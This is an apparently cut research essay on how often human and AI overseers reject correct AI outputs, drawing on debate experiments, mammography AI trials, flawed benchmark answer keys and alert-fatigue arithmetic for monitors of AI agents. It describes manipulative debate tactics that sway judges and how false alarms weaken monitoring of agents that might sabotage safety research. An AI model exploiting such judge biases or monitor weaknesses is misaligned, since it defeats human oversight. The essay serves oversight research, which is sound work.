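In 2025, researchers tested debate on people who did have opinions. Carro and colleagues call this experiment the closest to their own. The researchers recruited 68 judges in the United States, some with mainstream and others with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 topics such as the origin of the virus and whether vaccines and masks work. Each judge assessed several factual claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant.

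Judges rejected the consultant's answer in 25% of the 83 sessions in which it correctly contradicted them. The 95% confidence interval would be about 17% to 36% if the sessions were independent, but it should be somewhat wider because the same people judged more than one claim. This is an unusually direct measurement of how often people reject a correct AI output they disagree with.

The judges were also easy to mislead. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge gave it up about half the time. If consultants who contradicted a judge had been right as often as wrong, only 60% of the judges who changed their minds would have switched to the right answer. In this experiment, being too easily persuaded was a bigger problem than being too stubborn.

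Judges did better with debate, choosing the right answer 70.1% of the time. But among those who had started wrong and highly confident, two thirds were still wrong afterwards. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 25% for consultancy, which includes less confident judges. Debate may also make a judge's mistake harder to correct in one respect, because an articulate AI system defends it.

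A later version of the study added claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by between 4% and 10% across the two subjects. On COVID-19, its advantage was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptical judges. This is weak evidence that sceptics are harder to help, because the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.13) and the two groups were about equally accurate after debates.

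Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and the imaging of black holes. The 507 participants, who were not experts, first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

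One of the specific pairs was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided that supersonic passenger flight wasn't viable. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 debated the pair, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The debater for the true statement pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Participants then chose again.

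Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among its 80 participants. Eighteen people abandoned a right answer and 16 abandoned a wrong one, but the participants' average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate, because the main group's accuracy began below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller but more reliable, since 58 of the 83 people who changed their answer changed to the right one, far more than chance would explain.

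The next table combines the three groups, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Answer before the debate | People | Rejected the correct side after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 157 | 25 (16%) |
| Wrong | 167 | 109 (65%) |
| All | 324 | 134 (41%) |

Judges who disagreed with the correct side beforehand were about four times as likely to reject it as those who agreed. Those who disagreed rejected it between 65% and 66% of the time in each of the three groups, more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

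Strong conviction can't be the main reason, because average confidence before the debate was only about 60 out of 100, and many people must have been guessing. A weak hunch seems to have been enough to keep most people on the wrong side when both debaters sounded plausible. It is harder to say how much of the 65% was unreasonable, because a confidence rating from 0 to 100 isn't a probability, and we can't use it to work out how far each judge should have moved. Carro and colleagues also had no group that answered twice without reading anything in between, so we don't know how often people would have changed their answer anyway.

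General beliefs mattered as well as specific ones. In the main group, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who held the false general belief and from 62% to 70% among those who held the true one. Those with the false belief improved more, partly because they had more room to, but people with false general beliefs stayed below 50% in every version of the experiment. None of the changes within these subgroups was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

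Correcting a judge on one point may also leave the underlying belief unchanged. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take the similarity to the main group's 57.6% as a sign that the correction carried over. This is weak evidence, because the true difference between the groups could be anywhere from 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other.

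Verdicts were somewhat more likely to be right when the judge was more confident. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right, but only about 28% of all verdicts were that confident. A company that acted only on these verdicts would still reject the correct side in a quarter of the cases it decided, and it would leave most cases undecided.

Some of these false rejections may not be mistakes. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but didn't ask experts in each field to check them. One general statement they counted as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. Someone who thinks an organ has to work in a patient could reasonably disagree.

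### Does it help to have more than one judge?

If individual judges often stick to their first answer, a panel might do better. Carro and colleagues used their existing data to test this, sorting 216 participants into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The members never met, and the majority's answer was taken as the group's answer. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the answers of more confident members counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

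Most of this improvement came from the debate itself. Individual judges in the three groups had already reached 58.6%, so a simple majority vote added about four points. The arithmetic of voting explains why it didn't add more. If each of three judges independently has a probability *p* of being right, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

When judges decide independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time, but three who are each right 44% of the time do so only 41% of the time.

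After the debate, groups in the experiment were right 83% of the time when most members held the true general belief, and 42% of the time when most held the false one. Voting makes a panel less likely to reject a true finding if most members would have accepted it anyway. But if most members share the same mistaken belief, as is likely when they all come from one organisation, voting can make the panel more likely to reject a true finding.

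Discussion helped even less. In one group, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict and then talked in a chat room with one to three others for three to ten minutes, while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, because seven people switched from the right answer to the wrong one and six switched the other way. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each held a discussion with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and their confidence also rose.

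These were short conversations between strangers about subjects that none of them knew well. Colleagues who can look things up, or who know which of them is the expert, may get more out of talking. But the experiment gives a reason not to treat a review committee's confidence as a sign that it is right.

### AI judges with false beliefs

Developers often use AI models as judges because human verdicts are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues tried to give such judges a prior belief by writing it into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Some prompts stated a true general belief and others a false one.

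Debate made some models worse at choosing the right statement when their instructions contained a false belief. The table shows how often each misinformed model chose correctly.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

After reading debates in which one side was right, Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief rejected that side 92% of the time. Its accuracy was lower than before the debate, but the difference could be due to chance. Its accuracy dropped more, from 14.7% to 5.6%, when the question after the debate concerned a different aspect of the subject. Copies with true beliefs became more accurate, so the debate had moved each copy further towards what it already believed. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought they had seen this polarization in students,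 but later researchers mostly failed to find it in people.

A single consultant had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when it had a false belief and fell from 92% to 75% when it had a true one. Carro and colleagues suggest that the model deferred to whichever advocate it heard. When two advocates disagreed, it could side with the one that matched its instructions.

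These models may not have believed anything in the way people do. Researchers told them to respond from an assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments. The outcome also depends on how researchers assign the beliefs. In the 2025 experiment on COVID-19, GPT-4o judges given the human participants' beliefs and demographic details reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves and 69.8% for GPT-4o without an assigned identity.

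Models without an assigned belief started with much higher accuracy, probably because they had seen the relevant facts in training. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

Panels of AI judges had the same weakness as panels of people. Going from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a well-informed majority abandoned the right answer during discussion. In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges on these panels also had varied demographic identities, so the improvement may not have come from the mixture of models.

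### When the wrong side argues better

Judges with no prior opinion can still reject the right side because the other side argues more effectively. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, using only facts from the story. The innocent suspect was the one readers of the original mystery had suspected most. Liu and colleagues analysed verdicts from 369 people, who each read one debate but not the story and earned an extra 50 cents if they named the culprit.

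In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They made the arguments longer, added technical jargon, used logical fallacies, or arranged the material so that the judge's first impression would dominate. The rewritten side was sometimes the one accusing the culprit and sometimes its opponent.

The tactics moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect held for both true and false accusations. If judges would otherwise reject the correct side half the time, they would reject it about 59% of the time when only the wrong side used such a tactic, and about 41% when only the right side did. Training a system on these verdicts would therefore reward it for using the tactics, whether or not it was telling the truth.

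The 8.6-point estimate combines all four tactics. Their separate estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. The researchers had also screened the rewritten debates with six AI judges, keeping a debate only if the tactic changed at least one judge's verdict in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The estimate therefore applies to rhetoric chosen because it seemed to work. This is a reasonable model of a debater trained to win, but it probably overstates the effect of ordinary wordiness or jargon.

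Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order appeared to matter more than any of the tactics, but the gap could just as well be because two of the mysteries were easier. The same side always spoke first in a given story, and there were only two stories of each kind.

Few participants noticed the manipulation. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid putting people on their guard. 88 people correctly identified the side that had used a tactic, and 48% of them had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the tactic may have helped them resist it, but people who have just rejected an argument may also be more likely to call it biased.

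The judges knew nothing about the suspects beforehand, so these results don't involve belief bias. They show that the correct side can lose often even when no judge is prejudiced against it.

### Judges who trust the AI

Most overseers of a capable AI system will know that it is usually right, so they will start out inclined to believe it. Recchia and colleagues studied people in this position. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. People who used the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Others also read brief AI-written arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

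People scored six points lower than the model, so they must have rejected at least six of its correct answers for every 100 questions, or 8% of the 75 it got right. If they also corrected some of its mistakes, they must have rejected more. This assumes that the model gave people the same answers as it gave when tested alone, which is uncertain because each person had a different conversation with it.

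For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial opinion, read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers told them the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct.

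After this research, participants were right 74% of the time. Those who also received the same model's list of useful questions to investigate were right 73% of the time. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer without research. They therefore lost at least as much accuracy by rejecting right answers as they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

Participants also became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had learned something. But if people weigh evidence well, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average as they learn more. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. When they found nothing against the model's answer, many participants took that as support for it. One participant,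 unable to answer a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

Bias may be only part of the explanation. The model was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and whatever makes a question hard for a model could also make the available web pages misleading. Experts also thought that only 39% of the suggested lines of research for those 12 questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

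Deference to a model can look like good oversight. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with an AI model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more likely to be right on questions of factual knowledge. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Someone who does this will rarely reject a correct answer, but won't catch the model's mistakes on subjects they don't understand.

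### Judges with nothing to lose

The people in these experiments had beliefs but no reason to want a particular side to win. The researchers paid them for their time and, in the detective study, for being right. No one's job depended on whether the United States had banned supersonic flights, and no one had told an employer or the public that it hadn't. The results therefore cover people who rejected correct answers because they disagreed with them or missed them for other reasons, not because the conclusions were unwelcome.

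The COVID-19 experiment comes closest to the missing case, since a person who has refused a vaccine may well hope that it doesn't work. But the researchers grouped people by what they believed, and most of them probably also hoped their beliefs were true, so we can't tell how much of the 25% was due to hope and how much to belief.

Recchia and colleagues describe a situation in which someone has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. That person may lean towards believing the model because it is usually right about other things and because their institution would benefit from a positive answer. In a debate on the question, the judge's prior beliefs and interests would both count against the side arguing that the model is unsafe.

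Experiments with small payments and political messages suggest that what people want to be true modestly affects how they read evidence, but none of the four main studies gave debate judges a reason to prefer one answer. Adding a few points for self-interest to the 41% or 65% in Carro and colleagues' results would not give a reliable rate for professional overseers, who would know more about the subject than people recruited online, would have more than a few hundred words to go on, and might have to defend their verdicts to colleagues. Those differences could lower the false-rejection rate by more than self-interest raises it.

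## How often do experts dismiss correct AI findings in their own field?

Radiologists who read screening mammograms resemble professional overseers much more closely than debate judges recruited online do. They are experts, their verdicts determine whether a woman is recalled for further tests, and later diagnoses often show who was right. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a panel settles the doubtful cases. If an AI system also reads the mammogram, the panel has to judge its flags too. The panel makes a false rejection when it dismisses an AI flag on a woman who has cancer.

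### Flags from the AI and flags from a colleague

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that added an AI reader to the usual two radiologists for 54,991 women at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. Panels discussed 5,480 of the women and recalled 1,348. The first two columns of figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, which reports on a later analysis of the panels' decisions. The last column is the product of the first two.

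| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Panels recalled 86 of the 1,886 women whom only the AI had flagged, and about 19 of those recalled (22%) had cancer. They recalled 263 of the 1,858 women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and about 9 of those recalled (3.4%) had cancer. Panels acted on the AI's flags about a third as often but found about twice as many cancers per woman flagged. The difference between 19 and 9 cancers could be due to chance (p is about 0.09), but the difference between 22% and 3.4% is too large for that.

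This suggests that the panels made too little use of the AI's flags. If they had recalled 14.2% of the AI-only group as well, they would have recalled 181 more women. Even if none of those 181 had cancer, about 7% of the women recalled from that group would have had it, twice the share among recalled women whom one radiologist had flagged.

But these figures don't give a false-rejection rate, because nobody has counted the cancers among the women who were sent home. The rate would be zero if none of the 1,800 dismissed women in the AI-only group had cancer, but 49% if one in a hundred did, because the panels would then have missed 18 cancers and found 19. According to AuntMinnie, the investigators plan to count the cancers that appeared later, but they do not seem to have published the results.

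The panels may also have had reasons other than distrust of the AI. The investigators acknowledge that the signs it flagged may have been less obvious to a radiologist. Two radiologists had also disagreed when only the AI flagged a mammogram, whereas one radiologist and the AI had disagreed when only a single radiologist flagged it. Some panels include the people who have already called the mammogram normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that both initial readers take part in Germany.

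### What happened to the women whom panels dismissed

Norwegian researchers have done this kind of follow-up for flags raised by people. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) draws on records of 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017. If either of two radiologists saw anything suspicious, the case went to a consensus discussion. After these discussions, the radiologists recalled 19,780 women and dismissed 30,242. Some of the dismissed women were later diagnosed with cancer, either between screenings (an interval cancer) or at the next screening two years later.

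The researchers' counts make it possible to estimate a false-rejection rate.

| | One radiologist flagged it | Both flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found after recall | 697 | 2,327 |
| Interval cancers after dismissal | 97 | 20 |
| Cancers found at the next screening after dismissal | 243 | 34 |
| Share of these cancers that followed a dismissal | 33% | 2% |

The 33% is probably too high, because some of the later cancers had not yet appeared when the radiologists dismissed the flag. The odds of a later cancer were only about 2.4 to 2.8 times as high among women whose flags were dismissed as among women whom nobody had flagged. Subtracting the cancers expected in any similar group lowers the rate to about 23%. So experts often reject correct findings from colleagues too. When one radiologist correctly suspected cancer and the other saw nothing, they dismissed the suspicion roughly a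 quarter to a third of the time.

The Norwegian figures also show that recall rates can be misleading. About 1.3% of the women dismissed after a single radiologist's flag later had cancer. If the same share applied to both groups in Stockholm, the panels' false-rejection rate would be 54% for AI-only flags and 69% for flags from one radiologist. The panels would then have done better with the AI's correct flags than with their colleagues', despite recalling fewer women. The two rates would be equal if about 2.4% of the dismissed AI-only group had cancer. That is quite possible, since among the women the panels recalled, the AI's flags were correct much more often than a single radiologist's.

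In a British study that followed up dismissed AI flags, researchers replaced the second radiologist's reading with an AI system's in the records of 50,000 women from two screening centres. Then 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases as they normally would, according to the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency. After arbitration, the AI arm's sensitivity (the share of cancers it caught) and specificity (the share of healthy women it cleared) were not meaningfully worse than those of two human readers.

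*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, while 28 were diagnosed between screening rounds and 52 at the next round. The arbitrators therefore dismissed the AI's correct flags for 80 women whose cancer the original screening had missed.

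Some of these dismissals were partly right. For 84 of the 93 women, experts had marked where the cancer was. In 36 of them, the AI had highlighted the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to reject the highlighted area even though the woman did have cancer. In the other 48 (57%), the AI had highlighted a real cancer. It had highlighted only the cancer in 24 of these women, the cancer and other places in 20, and one cancer but not another in four.

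The arbitrators said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm, so they hadn't simply overlooked its flags. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 women but only about half of the wider group. An arbitrator who sees the same spot on an older image may conclude that it is harmless, which is often a sensible inference.

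Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* describes arbitrators' dismissals of correct AI findings as occasional. Whether that is fair depends on how many of the AI's correct flags the arbitrators upheld. Such dismissals could leave a considerable number of cancers undetected. In a related study of 115,973 scans, the AI detected 25% of interval cancers, according to Imperial College London. Radiologists had originally read all of these scans as normal, so an arbitration panel may well do the same.

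### Do radiologists reject a flag because it comes from AI?

An experimenter can test whether radiologists treat AI findings differently by sometimes hiding the source of a finding. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test in Strasbourg, using the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists, chosen at random. Four other radiologists then each reviewed all 220 cases and could confirm, dismiss or add findings. In a random half of the cases, they learned who the first reader was. Every finding appeared as a plain box so that its style wouldn't reveal the source.

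The team counted each breast separately. First readers correctly flagged a cancer in 316 readings, and second readers dismissed 13 of these flags, or 4%. All 13 came from the AI. If the AI produced about half of the 316 correct flags, as the random assignment would suggest, second readers wrongly rejected about 8% of its correct flags and none of the radiologists'. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 13 readings may involve fewer than 13 cancers, since four people read the same mammograms.

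The label can't explain the difference, because in six of the 13 cases second readers didn't know that the flag came from the AI. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the label, but radiologists clearly also dismissed AI flags for other reasons.

The AI alone wrongly flagged about 28% of healthy breasts, compared with an average of 15% for the radiologists, and 23 of its false flags marked what looked like normal tissue. In one of the 13 cases, the AI correctly flagged a cancer in the right breast but wrongly flagged something in the left, and the second reader dismissed the correct flag. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that readers were overloaded with false flags, that some boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to the right spot, and that the tumours were hard to see. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11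 mm.

Knowing that the first reader was an AI system seems to have helped overall. It raised the share of readings in which second readers corrected one of the AI's mistakes from 13.6% to 19.1%, while adding at most one false rejection. Final sensitivity was still lower when the AI read first (85.2%) than when a radiologist did (90.7%). If second readers had kept the 13 flags they dismissed, sensitivity in the AI group would have been about 92%.

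The experiment helps explain why experts reject correct findings, but it does not show how often they do so in practice. Nearly two in five of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists also had no reason, beyond ordinary goodwill, to hope that a particular woman was healthy. The results from Strasbourg, Stockholm and Britain concern disagreement and correct findings that experts missed for reasons other than an unwelcome conclusion.

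### Distrust of algorithms in other work

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes fewer than people do. Participants in their experiments chose whether to base their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make errors were less likely to choose it, although it had outperformed the person.

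A larger experiment did not find that early mistakes had this effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Which version people saw made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven, perhaps because they checked each figure afresh or already had firm opinions about AI.

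Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with negative attitudes toward them rejected more correct figures than those with positive attitudes, but they also accepted fewer wrong ones and were more accurate overall.

Four of the seven figures were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject, so the results don't show that sceptics make better overseers in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic rejects 30% of correct figures and accepts 30% of wrong ones, while an enthusiast rejects 20% and accepts 45%. With four wrong figures out of seven, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 66%. If nine out of ten figures were correct, the sceptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast's rate would rise to 78%.

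People also rejected correct figures because they didn't understand them. One figure was correct only under a technical rule about how companies count emissions from the electricity they buy, and 79% of the workers rejected it. These workers were not experts, and a specialist in emissions accounting would presumably have done better.

In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and their diagnoses did not improve on average. A radiologist who underweights the AI's evidence may dismiss a correct warning, as may an overseer who discounts a red team's report too heavily.

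It is reasonable for radiologists to discount an AI's finding somewhat, because both work from the same image and their evidence overlaps. But Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists ignored this overlap, which would lead them to give the AI too much weight, and separately discounted the AI more than they should have.

Experts also need time to consider AI output they disagree with. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts the expert, and that working through such contradictions takes enough time and effort to make some experts stop using the tools. An expert in a hurry may dismiss a correct finding even if they have no opinion of AI.

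Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits their stereotypes, a tendency that resembles confirmation bias more than dislike of the conclusion. In an experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The effect did not appear in a further experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that officials had become more careful after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

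### When the AI misses the cancer

Experts can also trust an AI system too much. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment in which Taib and colleagues gave radiologists 60 mammograms to read with or without AI. The AI had failed to highlight a cancer on 14 of them. Radiologists working without the AI found 71% of these cancers, but those using it found only 39%. Eye tracking suggested that radiologists searched less thoroughly when they used the AI.

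False alarms did not easily mislead the same radiologists. On 14 other mammograms where the AI had highlighted something harmless, radiologists with the AI correctly cleared 39%, compared with 21% for those without it. True flags did not change how the radiologists searched.

Radiologists seem to have accepted the AI's opinion when it indicated no cancer and doubted it when it indicated cancer, a pattern that general trust or distrust of AI would not easily explain. This could be a reasonable habit in ordinary screening, where nearly all women are healthy. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that, at the general population's cancer rate, only 2.7% of the women recalled after the AI read first would have had cancer. A radiologist who leans towards "no cancer" will usually be right, but will miss some cancers that the AI overlooks and some that it correctly flags. Taib and colleagues used few mammograms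 and one company's software, so this explanation needs more testing.

### Correct answers that the answer key marks wrong

When experts test AI systems on many questions, they usually write the answers in advance and have a program do the marking. If one of their answers is wrong, the program rejects correct answers to that question even though nobody objects to them.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day. The researchers at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong. When they checked more closely with the specialists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected the mistakes, all of Astra's answers to those problems proved right, and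 its final score was 49 out of 50.

The specialists had to admit errors in their own work, which is mildly unwelcome, but they could settle the question by redoing the calculation. A radiologist who doubts an AI's flag has no such check and may not learn for years whether the flag was correct.

Older physics tests contained many more of these mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions from six tests. On three tests that drew on existing exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. Only four of these failures were the model's fault, and the other 148 were due to faulty marking, a wrong reference answer or a badly posed question.

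Not all of the 148 were false rejections, because an ambiguous question may have no single correct answer. Faulty marking is a clearer case of false rejection. One problem asked for the tension in a rope holding three balls of weight *P* together. The model answered *P*/(3√6) and the answer key gave √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the marking program gave the model zero.

On PHYBench, the test that included this problem, the original program accepted 26.5% of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to 100 questions. After Ansari and colleagues removed 13 flawed questions and marked the rest properly, the model scored 90.2%, or about 78 correct answers. If the model performed about equally well in both rounds of testing, the original program rejected roughly two thirds of its correct answers.

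Tests can reject correct AI work even after experts have reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI systems can fix real software bugs by running hidden tests on each fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later check of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because one of OpenAI's models often failed them. At least six engineers examined each of the 138. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, including 35.5% with tests so strict that they rejected many working fixes. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would have failed.

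These percentages cover only problems that a model had trouble with, so they overstate how common the flaws were in the whole test. The 35.5% is 49 problems, or about 10% of the full 500, although the remaining problems may include more flawed ones.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that test's problems are also broken. Some of the flaws cause wrong answers to be accepted rather than correct ones to be rejected. Engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the problems was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Auditors who examine only answers marked wrong would miss these false acceptances, and their corrections could only raise a model's score.

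## How do false alarms lead people to dismiss true ones?

Sossavi and colleagues suspected that radiologists in Strasbourg dismissed some of the AI's correct flags because it also raised so many false ones. Overseers of any system that looks for rare problems face the same difficulty, because most of its alerts will be false even if it is fairly accurate.

### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

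The positive predictive value of an alert system is the share of its alerts that are true. It depends on the base rate *b* (the share of cases that contain a real problem), the sensitivity *s* (the share of real problems that trigger an alert) and the false-alarm rate *q* (the share of harmless cases that trigger one). True alerts make up *bs* of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − *b*)*q*, so

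positive predictive value = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*q*)

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 records of AI agents' work, and one record in 1,000 contains a real problem. The monitor catches 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 2% of harmless records. It will raise 90 true alerts and 1,998 false ones, so only 4.3% of its alerts will be true. The table shows what happens if one of these three rates changes.

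| | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.2% | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Problems ten times as common | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Problems ten times as rare | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of alerts that are true, while catching the last 10% of real problems hardly changes it. As the last row shows, if an AI developer makes its agents ten times less likely to misbehave but keeps the same monitor, its reviewers will find that almost every alert is false.

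With 4.3% of alerts correct, reviewers check about 23 alerts for each real problem they find. Checking is still worthwhile if the harm from missing a problem outweighs the effort of 23 checks, as it easily would if an agent were sabotaging safety research. But a reviewer who has just read 22 harmless records may not read the next one as carefully.

### The cry-wolf effect

False alarms weaken people's response to later warnings, including true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In the experiments behind his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, then cancelled it. They showed weaker physical signs of fear when he threatened them again.

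Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often students responded to alarms that interrupted a task, when 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern known as probability matching. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that clinicians may do the same with medical alerts.

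Probability matching is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alerts from false ones. If reviewers of the original monitor responded to a random 4.3% of its alerts, they would ignore about 96% of the true ones. They would do better to check every alert or none, depending on how much work a check takes and how much harm a missed problem does. But people can usually tell some true alerts from false ones. The physicians in Park and colleagues' study followed 46% of the relevant alerts, even though only 7% of all alerts were relevant.

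The effect can be weaker outside the laboratory. Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of aircraft on conflicting courses, and 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Many had redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

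Tornado warnings seem to be different. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. One possible reason is that controllers can check an alert against their own screens, while a family at home has to take a tornado warning on trust. If so, false alarms should do the most harm where overseers can't easily check an alert.

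### Overload or desensitisation?

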